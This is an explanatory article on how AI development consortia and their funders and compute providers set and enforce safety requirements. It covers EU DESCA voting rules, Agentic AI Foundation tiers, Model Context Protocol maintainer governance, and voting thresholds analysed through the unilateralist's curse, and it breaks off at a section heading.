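# How AI development consortia decide on safety, and how funders and compute providers can impose requirements from outside

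## What is an AI development consortium, and who has influence without a vote?

An AI development consortium is a group of two or more independent organisations that jointly build an AI model, protocol or toolset under an agreement. The members may be companies, universities, public bodies or, in some proposals, states. They join because each lacks something that another has, such as training data, specialist staff or access to the thousands of chips that a large model requires. The convenor is the organisation that starts the consortium, invites the members and usually coordinates the work. The decision body is the assembly, board or committee that has the power to decide under the members' own rules.

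Other organisations fund a consortium or supply resources to it without having a vote in its decision body. These external parties include charities that make grants and cloud companies that rent out chips. They can influence AI safety by attaching safety requirements to what they provide. A safety requirement is a test, safeguard or limit that the consortium must meet before it may train a model, continue training it or release it. Few consortia publish their decision rules, so outside observers have to infer them mostly from announcements, membership pages and what the members visibly do.

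A single company may have dozens of teams and subsidiaries working on one model, but its management can overrule all of them. Consortium members have no shared management, and a member that dislikes a decision can leave and take its people with it, unless the agreement forbids that. In a customer contract, such as when a developer rents chips or a bank pays a developer to adapt a model, the buyer and supplier do not decide together what to build. The distinction is less clear when the supplier also lends engineers and helps choose the design.

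A group can be called a consortium without fitting the definition above. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) describes a Safe AI Agent Consortium, whose core members include Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Stanford. The group is drafting guidelines for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some autonomy), which makes it a safety forum. Its members build no model together, and each decides alone what to train and release. The group may later develop shared benchmarks and testing protocols, and that part of its work would come close to fitting the definition.

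### Four forms

Existing and seriously proposed consortia take roughly four forms. In one, a supplier leads. NVIDIA (2026), which makes AI chips, launched the Nemotron Coalition in March 2026 with eight AI companies, which are to contribute data, evaluations and expertise to an open model trained on NVIDIA's cloud. Another form is the publicly funded research project, such as OpenEuroLLM, in which universities, companies and computing centres build open language models for the official languages of the EU and beyond. Neither NVIDIA's announcement nor OpenEuroLLM's home page includes a rule for making decisions.

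A foundation with paying members is more transparent. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025) began when Anthropic, Block and OpenAI each gave a protocol or tool to a new body under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects. Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting AI models to tools and data. The foundation had 146 members by February 2026, according to its board chair, Nalley (2026), in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*. By then OpenAI and Anthropic, which otherwise compete, had jointly built an extension to MCP.

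The remaining form, a project between states, has only been proposed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and private firms that would commit in advance to buying the next generation of AI chips, build a cluster from them and train a leading model. The paper compares this to the Joint Strike Fighter programme, in which one lead contractor works with subcontractors from several participating countries.

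### What a large model needs, and what a supplier can take away

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) divides the technical inputs of AI into data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute", and adds the people who produce and combine them. All of these depend on money, which pays for salaries, data licences and chips.

To have leverage, a party needs to supply an input that it can still withdraw after the work has begun. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, so a member that has handed over a dataset can go to court over misuse but cannot easily get every copy back. An employer can recall its engineers, but their code and much of what they taught their colleagues will remain. A funder can stop paying, but any other funder's money would serve equally well. Compute is unusual because the consortium uses it up as it arrives, while the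 chips stay in the provider's building. A provider whose contract allows it can therefore end access immediately, without having to recover anything.

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make compute a good point of control:

- Outsiders can detect it, because large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that draw a great deal of power.
- Its owner can exclude a user from it, since a chip is a physical object.
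- Providers can measure and report how much of it a project has used.
- A handful of firms dominate several steps in the making of the chips.

Sastry and colleagues wrote for policymakers, and their argument applies only partly to a single cloud provider, because a cloud company can cut off only its own customers, while a government can cut off a whole class of buyers. At the time, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the cloud market outside China, and most major developers either belonged to one of the three or had a compute partnership with one. A consortium that loses its provider therefore has some alternatives, but not many.

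Suppliers also have their own reasons not to refuse. *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington*, from Tom's Hardware, points out that the success of the Nemotron models would keep NVIDIA's chips and software at the centre of the market. A company in that position gains from more training, so it would probably not stop a training run lightly.

How much a refusal hurts depends on the stage of model development at which it comes. In training, chips run an algorithm over vast amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers (often billions) that determine its output. The long first run produces a base model. Post-training then makes the base model more useful and, the developers hope, safer, for instance by further training on chosen examples or by rewarding answers that people prefer. Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024 that post-training typically uses much less compute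 than the first run, though the gap may have narrowed since, as developers rely more heavily on training by reward.

Releasing a model means making it available to others. A developer can host the model, so that users send requests to its servers, or publish the weights for anyone to download, which gives the model "open weights". A hosted model uses compute for every answer, so it needs a compute provider for as long as it is available. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that running finished models made up 90% of its workload. The owner of a hosted model can later withdraw it, but nobody can recall open weights. The Nemotron Coalition and OpenEuroLLM both intend to publish their models openly, so a supplier to either of them that wants to prevent a dangerous release has to act before it happens.

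### Who may decide, and whose refusal stops the work

Formal authority is the right to decide under the consortium's rules, while practical control is the ability to stop the work by refusing to take part in it. If the consortium publishes its charter, readers can learn from it who has formal authority. Practical control is less well documented, and readers usually have to infer it from who supplies what and how quickly another supplier could replace them.

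Formal authority can also be split. The Agentic AI Foundation guarantees each of its eight top-tier members a seat on its governing board for $350,000. According to the Model Context Protocol (2025) project, the board decides on budgets, members and the admission of new projects, while each project keeps full autonomy over its technical direction. A company with a seat can therefore vote on whether to fund a security project, but the seat gives it no vote on whether MCP should require a particular security check, which is up to the project's maintainers.

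An invented consortium illustrates the difference between authority and control. Three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, agree to build a model and publish its weights. Each has one seat on the board, and a decision needs two votes. Harbour, a charitable funder, has promised $60 million in two payments. Northgate, a cloud company, will supply a cluster of chips for four months. Neither Harbour nor Northgate has a seat.

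| Party | Vote | What it brings | If it refuses before training | If it refuses after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder (developer, convenor) | Yes | Training team and code | Work stops until the others find a new team | The others can still publish the weights they hold |
| Birch (developer) | Yes | Most of the data | Months of delay | No effect on release |
| Cedar (developer) | Yes | Safety tests, medical expertise | Training goes ahead, with weaker tests | The others can publish with weaker tests |
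| Harbour (funder) | No | $60 million in two payments | Work stops unless another funder steps in | The consortium loses any payment still due |
| Northgate (cloud provider) | No | Cluster for four months | Training stops until the members find another cluster | No effect, if the members have copied the weights elsewhere |

Cedar has a third of the votes but hardly any practical control, because Alder and Birch can outvote it and go ahead with a training run it opposes. Northgate has no vote, but no run can start without its cluster or one like it.

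How much that is worth to Northgate depends on the members' outside option, which is what they would get if they refused its terms. If a rival offers the same cluster next week at the same price, Northgate's refusal delays them by a week. If every comparable cluster is taken for the next year, they may lose the project. Northgate's own outside option is the next customer in the queue, and the longer the queue is, the less Northgate loses by saying no.

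Northgate's influence is strongest before and during training, and mostly disappears once Alder has a copy of the weights on its own disks. After training but before Alder has that copy, the only weights may be on Northgate's servers, and Northgate could lock the members out of their own model, whatever the contract says about ownership.

This kind of practical control is also limited. Northgate can stop a run or set terms for continuing, but it cannot make Alder's engineers design a better safeguard.

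For real consortia, this kind of analysis remains partly guesswork. It is documented that the first Nemotron model trains on NVIDIA's cloud, and it is fairly safe to infer that NVIDIA could therefore halt the project over a safety concern. It is much harder to tell from outside whether NVIDIA's partners could halt it.

### Conditions and pledges

An external party has two main ways to turn practical control into a safety requirement. One is to attach a condition to money or compute, which the provider can withhold or withdraw if the condition is breached. Northgate's contract, for example, might end access to the cluster if the members skip an agreed test halfway through training. The members know and accept this term when they sign, and they bear the penalty if they break it.

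A pledge is a provider's public promise about its own future conduct. Northgate might announce that it will supply compute only to projects that pass stated tests. Alder, Birch and Cedar have agreed to nothing and may never have dealt with Northgate, but they may still design their project to qualify. If Northgate later supplies an untested project, it breaks its own promise and mainly risks its reputation, unless the law or a contract gives someone a claim.

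Northgate can make the pledge in public and also put the same test into each customer's contract, which makes the test a condition. If it signs a contract without that term, the members don't owe Northgate the test, however strict its public pledge is.

### Why members disagree about safety

This would matter less if consortium members could be relied on to settle safety questions well among themselves. They do share an interest in avoiding a bad release, because its consequences tend to reach all of them. For example, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot have all adopted MCP, so a weakness in the protocol affects the products of several competing companies. Nalley describes one weakness that the maintainers are working on, in which attackers trick users into granting access they didn't mean to give.

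The members benefit from speed much less equally. For example, NVIDIA says in its announcement that the Nemotron partners continue to develop their own models and platforms alongside the shared one. A delay to the shared model could hold up one partner's next product without affecting another's.

This can defeat a worthwhile test, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an outside laboratory could check the model of Alder, Birch and Cedar for dangerous capabilities, but the test would delay release by eight weeks. All three estimate a 4% chance that the test would prevent a bad release, and each expects that a bad release would cost it $150 million in lawsuits and lost customers. The test is therefore worth 0.04 × $150 million, or $6 million, to each of them. The delay would cost Alder, which is racing a competitor, $9 million. It would cost Birch $7 million and Cedar, which has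 no product waiting, $1 million. Alder and Birch vote against the test, even though it is worth $18 million to the three together and would cost them $17 million.

Cedar could try to buy Birch's vote. The test would leave Cedar $5 million better off and Birch $1 million worse off, so a payment of $2 million would leave both better off. But Cedar would have to rely on Birch's own estimate of what the delay would cost it, and Birch could get a larger payment by exaggerating.

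The vote also depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well. If Birch put the chance at 5% instead of 4%, the test would be worth $7.5 million to it and it would vote in favour. Two members with identical interests can therefore cast opposite votes because they interpret the same limited evidence slightly differently.

These sums leave out costs to anyone outside the consortium. If a bad release also did $1 billion of damage to the public, the test would be worth another $40 million, but a member that counted only its own costs would ignore that amount. Harbour, as a charity, might well count it and insist on the test. Northgate is harder to predict because it has a reputation to protect but also has another customer waiting for the cluster.

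## How do the members of a consortium take decisions?

Alder, Birch and Cedar could decide on the outside test in one meeting, because any two of them made a majority. A consortium of twenty needs rules on who can call a vote, how many members must attend, how many must agree, and what outvoted members can still do. European research projects and open-source software foundations have published the most detailed such rules. Few of them mention safety, so their effect on a safety requirement is partly a matter of interpretation.

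### DESCA, the model agreement for EU research

DESCA (Development of a Simplified Consortium Agreement) is a template for the contract that the members of an EU research project sign with one another. Most projects in Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, must have such a contract. *DESCA 2.1 released* (2026), a notice from BayFOR, a Bavarian centre that advises applicants, calls DESCA the de facto standard.

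Version 2.0 of DESCA's *Model Consortium Agreement for Horizon Europe* (2024) sets the thresholds for votes. Version 2.1 came out in March 2026 and has probably kept them. None of the main changes that BayFOR lists concerns voting, and the Czech Academy of Sciences' *DESCA Model Consortium Agreement updated* (2026) adds only a change on reallocating the budget at the end of a project. BayFOR also reports that the drafters aligned 2.1 with a 2025 edition for projects with unfunded partners. A group of Czech, Slovak and Hungarian nuclear regulators and technical organisations based its *Commercial Grade Items Acceptation Methodology Consortium Agreement* (2026) on that edition, and the group's agreement has the same quorum, majorities and veto as version 2.0.

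The members can change all these default numbers before they sign. DESCA suggests, for instance, that some consortia may prefer a simple majority. Larger projects can also choose a variant that adds an executive board to the assembly.

Under DESCA, the General Assembly takes the decisions. Each member organisation sends one representative and has one vote, regardless of its size or contribution. The coordinator, which deals with the funder for the group, normally chairs the assembly. The assembly meets at least every six months, but any member can demand an extra meeting in writing or add an item to the agenda. A single member can therefore force a vote on a safety test, even if the coordinator would rather avoid one.

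A meeting can decide only if two-thirds of the members attend or send someone to represent them. A motion then needs two-thirds of the votes cast. For a consortium of 20 members the quorum is 14, since two-thirds of 20 is 13.3. DESCA also allows decisions in writing, which need the agreement of 51% of all members. If everyone present at a meeting votes, the numbers are:

| How the 20 members decide | Votes that carry a motion | Votes that block it |
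|---|---|---|
| Meeting with 14 present | 10 | 5 |
| Meeting with 17 present | 12 | 6 |
| Meeting with all 20 present | 14 | 7 |
| In writing | 11 | 10, counting members who do not reply |

Attendance can decide the outcome of a vote. Suppose 15 members want a safety test and 5 oppose it. If all 20 attend, the test passes by 15 votes to 5. If six supporters miss the meeting and send no proxy, the other nine are one vote short of the ten they need, and the five opponents block a test that three-quarters of the members want.

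Members who oppose a motion do better to vote against it than to boycott the meeting. In an assembly of 20, seven votes are enough to defeat a motion when everyone attends. If those seven stay away, the remaining 13 are too few to decide, and the chair must call another meeting within 15 days. If that meeting also lacks a quorum, the chair calls an extraordinary one, which can decide however few members attend. The boycott therefore delays the motion by about three weeks, after which the other 13 can pass it without the seven.

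### Decisions in writing, and how long a decision takes

Only the coordinator can start a written decision, by sending the members a proposal and giving them at least ten days to reply. An earlier version of DESCA required two-thirds of all members to agree in writing. The drafters lowered this to 51% because they found the old rule much more cumbersome than a meeting, where the agreement of about 44% of all members can be enough (two-thirds of the votes when two-thirds of the members take part).

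The lower threshold for written votes gives the coordinator some power over the result. Suppose 12 of the 20 members want to release a model without further tests and 8 object. The motion would fail at a full meeting, where it needs 14 votes, but pass in a written vote, where it needs only 11. The eight objectors can demand a meeting to reverse the decision, but reversing it would also take a two-thirds majority. A coordinator could use a written vote in the same way to add a safety requirement.

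Neither route is quick. A decision taken at a meeting binds the members only once they have accepted the minutes. The chair must give at least 7 days' notice of an extraordinary meeting and has up to 10 days after it to send out the draft minutes. The members then have 15 days to object to their accuracy. If a test finds a dangerous capability during training, a decision to pause could take 32 days to become binding, even if the chair calls the meeting at once. Northgate's cluster is available for about 120 days, so more than a quarter of the run could pass before the decision binds anyone. The members can stop voluntarily on the first day, but the delay matters if the member that runs the training refuses to.

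When members take a decision in writing, they have 15 days after learning the result to veto it, but the clause does not make clear whether the coordinator must wait until those 15 days have passed before declaring the decision binding. This would hardly matter for most research decisions, since the members could reverse them. But if the decision is to publish a model's weights, a veto on the tenth day may come too late to prevent their release.

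The matters reserved for the assembly include changes to the plan of work, the admission and withdrawal of members, breaches of the agreement, and proposals to suspend or end the project, but not the release of a model. The assembly may also take decisions on its own initiative, though, so it could presumably adopt a safety requirement or forbid a release by the ordinary two-thirds majority. If a new test changes the description of the work or the budget in the grant agreement, the assembly has to propose the change to the funder and get its agreement. It also has to ask the funder before suspending the project.

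### The veto

A member that loses a vote may still be able to veto the decision. DESCA gives this right to any member that can show the decision would "severely" affect its work, schedule, costs, liabilities, intellectual property or other legitimate interests. If the item was on the original agenda, the member has to use its veto during the meeting, so a member that neither attends nor sends a proxy loses the right. If the members added the item later, a member can veto the decision up to 15 days after it receives the draft minutes.

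After a veto, the members must make every effort to find a solution that satisfies all of them. The veto clause does not provide for a vote to override the objecting member, or for anyone to judge whether the harm is severe enough. A member that thinks a veto is unjustified can use the agreement's procedure for settling disputes, but this may take longer than the other members are willing to wait.

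A member can use this right to block a safety test or to block a release without one. If Birch had joined Cedar in voting for the eight-week test, Alder would have lost by two votes to one, but it could still have vetoed the test on the ground that the delay would cost it $9 million. Cedar could make a similar argument against an untested release, because a bad release would cost it $150 million. Cedar's case would be harder to prove, though, because the delay to Alder is certain, while Cedar's loss is only a 4% risk, based on an estimate that the other members may dispute.

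Cedar can also veto only decisions that the assembly makes. When its motion to require the test fails, there is no decision to veto, and the release can go ahead under the existing plan. If the plan instead requires the assembly to approve every release, Cedar can veto the approval. The DESCA veto therefore tends to protect whatever the members agreed at the start, and a member that cares about safety gains most from it if the original plan already includes a test or a vote before release.

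### Removing a member

A consortium may also need to deal with a member that ignores an agreed test. Under DESCA, the assembly must first find that the member has breached its obligations. The nuclear regulators' agreement, which follows DESCA here, then gives the member 30 days from a formal notice to remedy the breach. If the breach is substantial and the member cannot remedy it, or does not do so in time, the assembly may declare the member a "Defaulting Party" and end its participation. The nuclear agreement also makes a defaulting member pay the others' reasonable extra costs for doing its work, normally up to its own share of the project's total costs.

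A member accused of a breach can vote on the finding but cannot veto it, and it loses its vote once the assembly declares it in default. These rules help a large majority to discipline one member, but they give Cedar little help if Alder and Birch both skip the test, because Cedar cannot get the assembly to find a breach with only one of the three votes.

Removal is also a weak remedy if the breach is the release of open weights, although the assembly can skip the 30-day period when a breach is irreversible.

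### Partners that bring their own resources

The nuclear agreement includes rules for "associated partners". These organisations do part of the work but receive no EU money and do not sign the grant agreement. They can vote on most matters, but not on the distribution of EU money or changes to the budget, and they do not count towards the quorum for those votes.

A cloud company could join an AI project on these terms and supply its chips at its own expense. It would then be a member instead of an external party, with a vote on safety requirements and possibly the use of the veto. It would also have agreed to abide by the assembly's decisions, including any it dislikes. Whether a company like Northgate would want this probably depends on how much a vote would add to the practical control it already has as the supplier.

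### OpenEuroLLM's rules are unknown

OpenEuroLLM, the EU project for open language models, also has 20 members, according to *OpenEuroLLM*, a page by ÚFAL, the institute at Charles University in Prague that coordinates the project. Peter Sarlin of AMD Silo AI, a Finnish company, co-leads the project. Some members are public supercomputing centres, so at least some of the compute providers belong to the consortium.

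There is no good evidence that OpenEuroLLM's members use the DESCA numbers. They have apparently not published their consortium agreement. Such documents do sometimes appear in the Czech state's contract register, which contains the nuclear regulators' agreement. For OpenEuroLLM, the entry in a Czech research database, TA ČR's *Open European Family of Large Language Models*, gives only the number of a contract for co-funding from the Czech education ministry. That contract covers the Czech share of the funding and would not contain the members' voting rules. The EU funds OpenEuroLLM through its Digital Europe Programme, whereas DESCA's drafters wrote for Horizon Europe and warn that other kinds of project will probably need to adapt the text.

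It is not known which members of OpenEuroLLM could adopt a safety requirement by vote, or whether any of them could veto a release.

### Paid seats at the Agentic AI Foundation

Under DESCA a small university has the same vote as a large company. In the Agentic AI Foundation, a member's formal influence depends partly on what it pays. The Agentic AI Foundation charges these fees to organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation, and somewhat more to others:

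| Tier | Fee | Place in the foundation's government |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board |
| Gold | $200,000 | Can nominate a candidate for a shared, elected board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | Can nominate people for committees and join working groups |
| Associate (approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies) | None | Can take part in the work, but has no vote and no board seat |

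All eight Platinum places are taken, so a newcomer cannot buy a guaranteed board seat. According to Nalley, the Gold members gained a representative on the board, Zhong Wu of Shopify, in January 2026. Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) reports that the foundation had 190 member organisations by May. All but a few of them could influence the board only through an election or by persuasion. The April 2026 version of Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* promised the Platinum tier "full voting rights on key governance and policy decisions". It did not explain which decisions these are or how many votes they need, though the foundation's charter presumably does.

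The board has appointed a Technical Committee with one representative from each Platinum member. The committee sets the requirements for projects that want to join the foundation and reviews their applications. According to a mirrored copy of the Agentic AI Foundation's guide for applicants, a project needs the votes of more than half of all committee members, and then the approval of the governing board. With eight members on the committee, five have to vote in favour. An absence has the same effect as a vote against, so a project can't be approved if four members are absent.

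The admission of a new project is probably the foundation's clearest opportunity to impose a safety requirement. The committee could insist, for example, that every new project has a process for handling reported security flaws. It probably cannot impose the same requirement on projects it has already admitted, because they have technical autonomy. Nothing published suggests that a board member can stop a project from releasing a new version.

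Member organisations without a board seat can help draft proposals in the seven working groups the board has set up, which are open to every tier. One group covers security and privacy, and another covers governance, risk and regulation. A university could help write a security proposal, for example, but the groups can only pass their proposals to the board and the Technical Committee, where the university has no vote.

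### Maintainers of the Model Context Protocol

The governance rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), one of the foundation's projects, reserve no seats for companies. Only individuals hold positions, and they keep them if they change employers. Maintainers look after parts of the project, such as its software development kits or documentation. Core Maintainers are responsible for the specification, which defines how the protocol works, and can overrule a maintainer by majority vote. Lead Maintainers can veto any decision by either group.

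The Model Context Protocol project has two Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, and six other Core Maintainers. When it announced Delimarsky's appointment in April 2026, the project explained that it had adopted its governance rules so that no one person would become a bottleneck (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Someone who wants the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to require a new security check has to submit a written proposal to change the specification. The Core Maintainers meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on such proposals. MCP's *Contributor Ladder*, which defines the project's roles, also lets them approve breaking changes, which would stop some existing software from working with the protocol. A compulsory security check could easily be a breaking change, because older programs would not perform it. Neither the governance rules nor the *Contributor Ladder*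 states how many votes a proposal needs.

The Core Maintainers can therefore adopt a safety requirement unless a Lead Maintainer vetoes it. They can also block a major revision of the specification that they consider unsafe, because it needs their approval. Either of the two Lead Maintainers can block such a revision alone. If the two disagree about a proposal, the one who opposes it presumably prevails, since either can veto it alone.

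The governance rules are less clear on whether a Lead Maintainer could impose a security check that the Core Maintainers had rejected. They call the Lead Maintainers the "final decision makers", which suggests that they could, but the only specific powers they list are vetoing decisions and appointing and removing Core Maintainers. A Lead Maintainer could still get the check adopted by replacing enough of the people who voted against it, though those removed might leave the project and take much of the community with them. The *Contributor Ladder* also calls for Lead Maintainers to step in only on contested questions of governance, or when the Core Maintainers cannot reach a decision.

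The Core Maintainers cannot easily remove this veto. Only a Lead Maintainer can propose a change to the governance rules, and two-thirds of all Core Maintainers must approve it. There are eight Core Maintainers, including the Lead Maintainers, so six would have to agree. LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that legally hosts MCP, must also approve the change. This approval is the host's only documented say in how MCP makes decisions.

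Companies still have influence despite the rule against company seats. Nalley describes the Core Maintainers Soria Parra and Paul Carleton as working for Anthropic, and Nick Cooper as coming from OpenAI. Clare Liguori, who joined the group in April, works for Amazon's cloud business. The *Contributor Ladder* requires maintainers to put the project's interests above any employer's. A Core Maintainer who settles a dispute inside a working group must not share an employer with either side. There seems to be no similar rule against voting on a safeguard that would be expensive for one's own employer, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much an employer's interests affect a vote.

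The maintainers' control is also limited to the official protocol. MCP's open licence lets any company copy and alter its code and specification. A company that dislikes a new security check can ship a version without it, although its product may then not work with everyone else's. A veto on an unsafe feature has the same weakness, since a company that wants it can build it separately.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

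The Open Secure AI Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation in September 2026, but there seems to be no published rule on who may adopt a safety requirement or stop a release. The choice of host does not settle this, because the Linux Foundation also hosts the Agentic AI Foundation, which guarantees board seats to the companies that pay the most, and MCP, which gives companies no seats.

### Rough consensus in BigScience and BigCode

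Two earlier projects made decisions largely without formal votes. BigScience, which the AI company Hugging Face convened in 2021, brought together more than a thousand researchers to build BLOOM, an open language model, on a French public supercomputer. BigCode, which Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow started in 2022, built the StarCoder models for writing computer code. Both divided the work among working groups for areas such as data, training, evaluation and licences, and aimed for rough consensus.

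Engineers who develop internet standards have long made decisions without counting votes. The chair of a group asks whether anyone has a serious objection that the group has not yet answered. Once the group has properly considered an objection, it can go ahead without the objector's agreement. There is no quorum, and no fixed number of people can block a proposal. Compared with a two-thirds rule, this method may give more influence to a single researcher with a good argument about a risk and less to a large group with a weak one. The outcome depends heavily on the chair, who judges which objections are serious.

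Both projects adopted the kind of limits that a safety requirement might contain. BigScience released BLOOM under a licence that forbids a list of harmful uses. BigCode released StarCoder under a similar licence and let programmers remove their code from its training data. These examples show that working groups can agree on restrictions without a formal vote, at least when the restrictions do not delay the release much.

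Neither project seems to have published a rule that let a particular number of participants stop a release. The convenors and the people running the training probably could have stopped one in practice, since they controlled the files. A participant in another working group could object, but would have had to persuade them to stop it.

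## Which voting rule suits a safety requirement?

Under DESCA, Cedar can veto an untested release only if the original plan puts the release to a vote. The effect of a voting threshold also depends on what happens if the vote fails. A two-thirds rule makes it harder to release a model if members must approve the release, but harder to impose a safety requirement if the model will be released unless members vote for the requirement.

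A consortium that takes safety seriously should probably require a vote before any release, set the approval threshold above a bare majority but below unanimity, and place a few tests entirely outside the members' control. The case for this rests mainly on theory and proposals.

### What happens if no motion passes

The default is what happens if the members pass no motion. Suppose a consortium has eight members and a motion needs two-thirds of their votes, which means six. Any three members then form a blocking minority, the smallest group whose opposition defeats a motion.

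Five of the eight members want an outside laboratory to test the model before release, and three want to release it now. A motion needs six votes to pass. If the existing plan allows the release, the five have to pass a motion to require the test. They are one vote short, so the model is released untested. If the plan instead forbids any release that the members have not approved, the three have to pass a motion to release the model. They are three votes short, so it is not released. The members' opinions are the same in both cases, so the default determines the outcome.

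The table gives the number of members who must want the test in order to prevent an untested release:

| Votes a motion needs | If release is the default | If no release is the default | Cases that the default decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 (simple majority) | 5 | 4 | 4 members want the test |
| 6 of 8 (two-thirds) | 6 | 3 | 3 to 5 members want it |
| 8 of 8 (unanimity) | 8 | 1 | 1 to 7 members want it |

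The default applies only to ties under a simple majority, but under unanimity it applies whenever the vote is not unanimous. Requiring a larger majority therefore does not improve safety by itself, and it reduces safety if the default is to release.

The voting rule for waivers needs the same care. If adopting a test takes six votes but waiving it takes only five, a bare majority can drop the test the day before release. A training run normally continues until somebody stops it, so the members who want to pause it have to find the votes. The plan could reverse this default by requiring a vote at the halfway point to continue the run.

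A cautious default lets any blocking minority demand concessions in return for its votes. Three members with no safety concerns could refuse to approve a release until the others gave them a larger share of the revenue. The others may find it hard to tell this apart from a real safety objection.

### The unilateralist's curse

Voting rules cannot prevent a release if each member holds a copy of the weights and can publish it alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why this is dangerous even if every member means well. When each of several agents can take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens. The more agents there are, the further the most optimistic estimate of its value is likely to be above the truth. The same effect makes the winner of an auction likely to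 overpay.

One of their examples is the wild rabbit in Australia. Many people could have introduced it, and in 1859 one of them, a grazier called Thomas Austin, released a few rabbits, thinking they could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In their model, a step has a true value V, which is negative if the step does harm. Each agent's estimate is V plus a random error, and F(x) is the probability that the error is less than x. A single agent mistakes a harmful step for a good one with probability p = 1 − F(−V). The probability that at least one of N agents makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and V is −1, then p is about 16%. With four agents, the chance that at least one takes the harmful step is about 50%.

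Suppose a model is dangerous, and each of eight members independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The probability that all eight judge it correctly is 0.9^8, or 43%, so if any one member can release the model, the chance of release is 57%. If five must agree to release it, at least five have to make the same mistake, and the probability of that is about 0.04%.

Bostrom and colleagues also discuss remedies other than voting. The agents can share their data and reasoning before acting, though they may still disagree afterwards. Or each can discount its own judgement by asking what it would believe if it turned out to be the only one in favour. In one version of the model, good and bad steps are equally likely and estimates have a typical error of 1. A lone agent should then act on any positive estimate, each of two agents only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only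 on an estimate above 1. Consortium members would find this correction hard to calculate and tempting to skip, so a vote is easier to enforce.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* disputes the common belief that the unilateralist's curse affects every kind of agent. Bostrom and colleagues would largely agree, since in their model the curse affects agents who take their own estimates at face value. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes a more radical objection, starting from Bostrom and colleagues' concession that history does not clearly favour conformity. They give the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to the documents would presumably have voted against leaking them.

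They answer that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may once have offset the curse. The historical objection also seems weaker for a model release than for a warning. A consortium can forbid any member to publish the weights on its own and still let every member tell a regulator about a failed test. Releases and warnings can't always be separated this way, because a detailed warning can spread dangerous knowledge.

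### What unanimity costs

If any one member can block a release, the unilateralist's curse works in reverse, and releases tend to be blocked more often than they should be. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some of these vetoes reflect national interests, and others may come from an honest but unusual view of what would do good.

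A rule that needs k votes in effect leaves the decision to the kth most optimistic member. This is the most optimistic member if one vote is enough, and the most pessimistic if the vote must be unanimous. Under majority voting, the deciding member is close to the middle of the group, so one badly mistaken member cannot determine the result.

Suppose that each of the eight members also has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a model that is in fact safe. The two kinds of mistake then trade off as follows:

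| Votes needed for release | Chance that a dangerous model goes out | Chance that a safe model does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 1 in 100 million |
| 5 | 0.04% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 0.002% | 4% |
| 7 | Less than 1 in a million | 19% |
| 8 | 1 in 100 million | 57% |

Raising the number of votes required for approval from one to five removes nearly all the danger while blocking almost no safe models. A further increase from six to eight blocks more than half of all safe models and removes very little additional danger.

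The best threshold depends on how common dangerous models are and how much damage they do. If one model in ten is dangerous, requiring five votes gives the lowest expected loss when releasing a dangerous model is between 9 and 729 times as harmful as blocking a safe one. Six votes are best between 729 and about 59,000 times. Unanimity is best only above 4.8 million times, a ratio that might fit a threat to human survival but not the $150 million loss that Cedar feared.

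The members could also treat a short pause differently from a final refusal. For example, they could let any two of the eight delay a release for 30 days. This rule would wrongly delay 19% of safe models, but the members would lose a month rather than the whole model. It would fail to delay fewer than one in a million dangerous models. The rule would need to limit repeated pauses, because otherwise two members could block a release permanently.

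### When members make the same mistake

All these figures assume that members make their mistakes independently. In practice they often read the same test report, written by the same team.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the shared test misses the danger and convinces all eight members. Each member's overall error rate stays at 10% if they also err independently about 5% of the time when the test works. If any one member can release the model, the chance of a dangerous release falls from 57% to 38%, because members now tend to err at the same time. Under the five-vote rule, the chance rises from 0.04% to 5%. Requiring unanimity would not help, because all eight members have read the same faulty report.

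Sharing data is still worthwhile if it makes each member less likely to be wrong. But once all members rely on the same test, they would gain more from a second, independent test than from requiring a larger majority. They can also keep some independence by writing down their judgements before discussing them.

Money can have a similar effect. Bostrom and colleagues assume that everyone acts for the common good, but Alder has a competitor to beat. If five of the eight members have products waiting for the model, they all have a reason to read an ambiguous result as reassuring, and five votes are enough. A six-vote rule would need support from at least one member with no product waiting. This suggests, as a rough test, that any threshold should be higher than the number of members who gain from the same mistake.

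The choice of members can also bias the vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some agents are unable to take a step only because they judged it a bad idea and so never developed the ability. A vote among those who can act excludes these agents. In an AI consortium, the organisations most worried about a model may have declined to help build it, so the members are likely to be more optimistic than the field as a whole.

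Giving votes to outside experts, or to people whom the release would affect, could correct for this, but it also creates a security risk. *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan, 2022) describes this risk for online groups that vote on AI projects. Voters need to know what they are voting on, so a group that discovers a dangerous technique has to share it with every voter, and any one of them could leak it.

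### When votes have different weights

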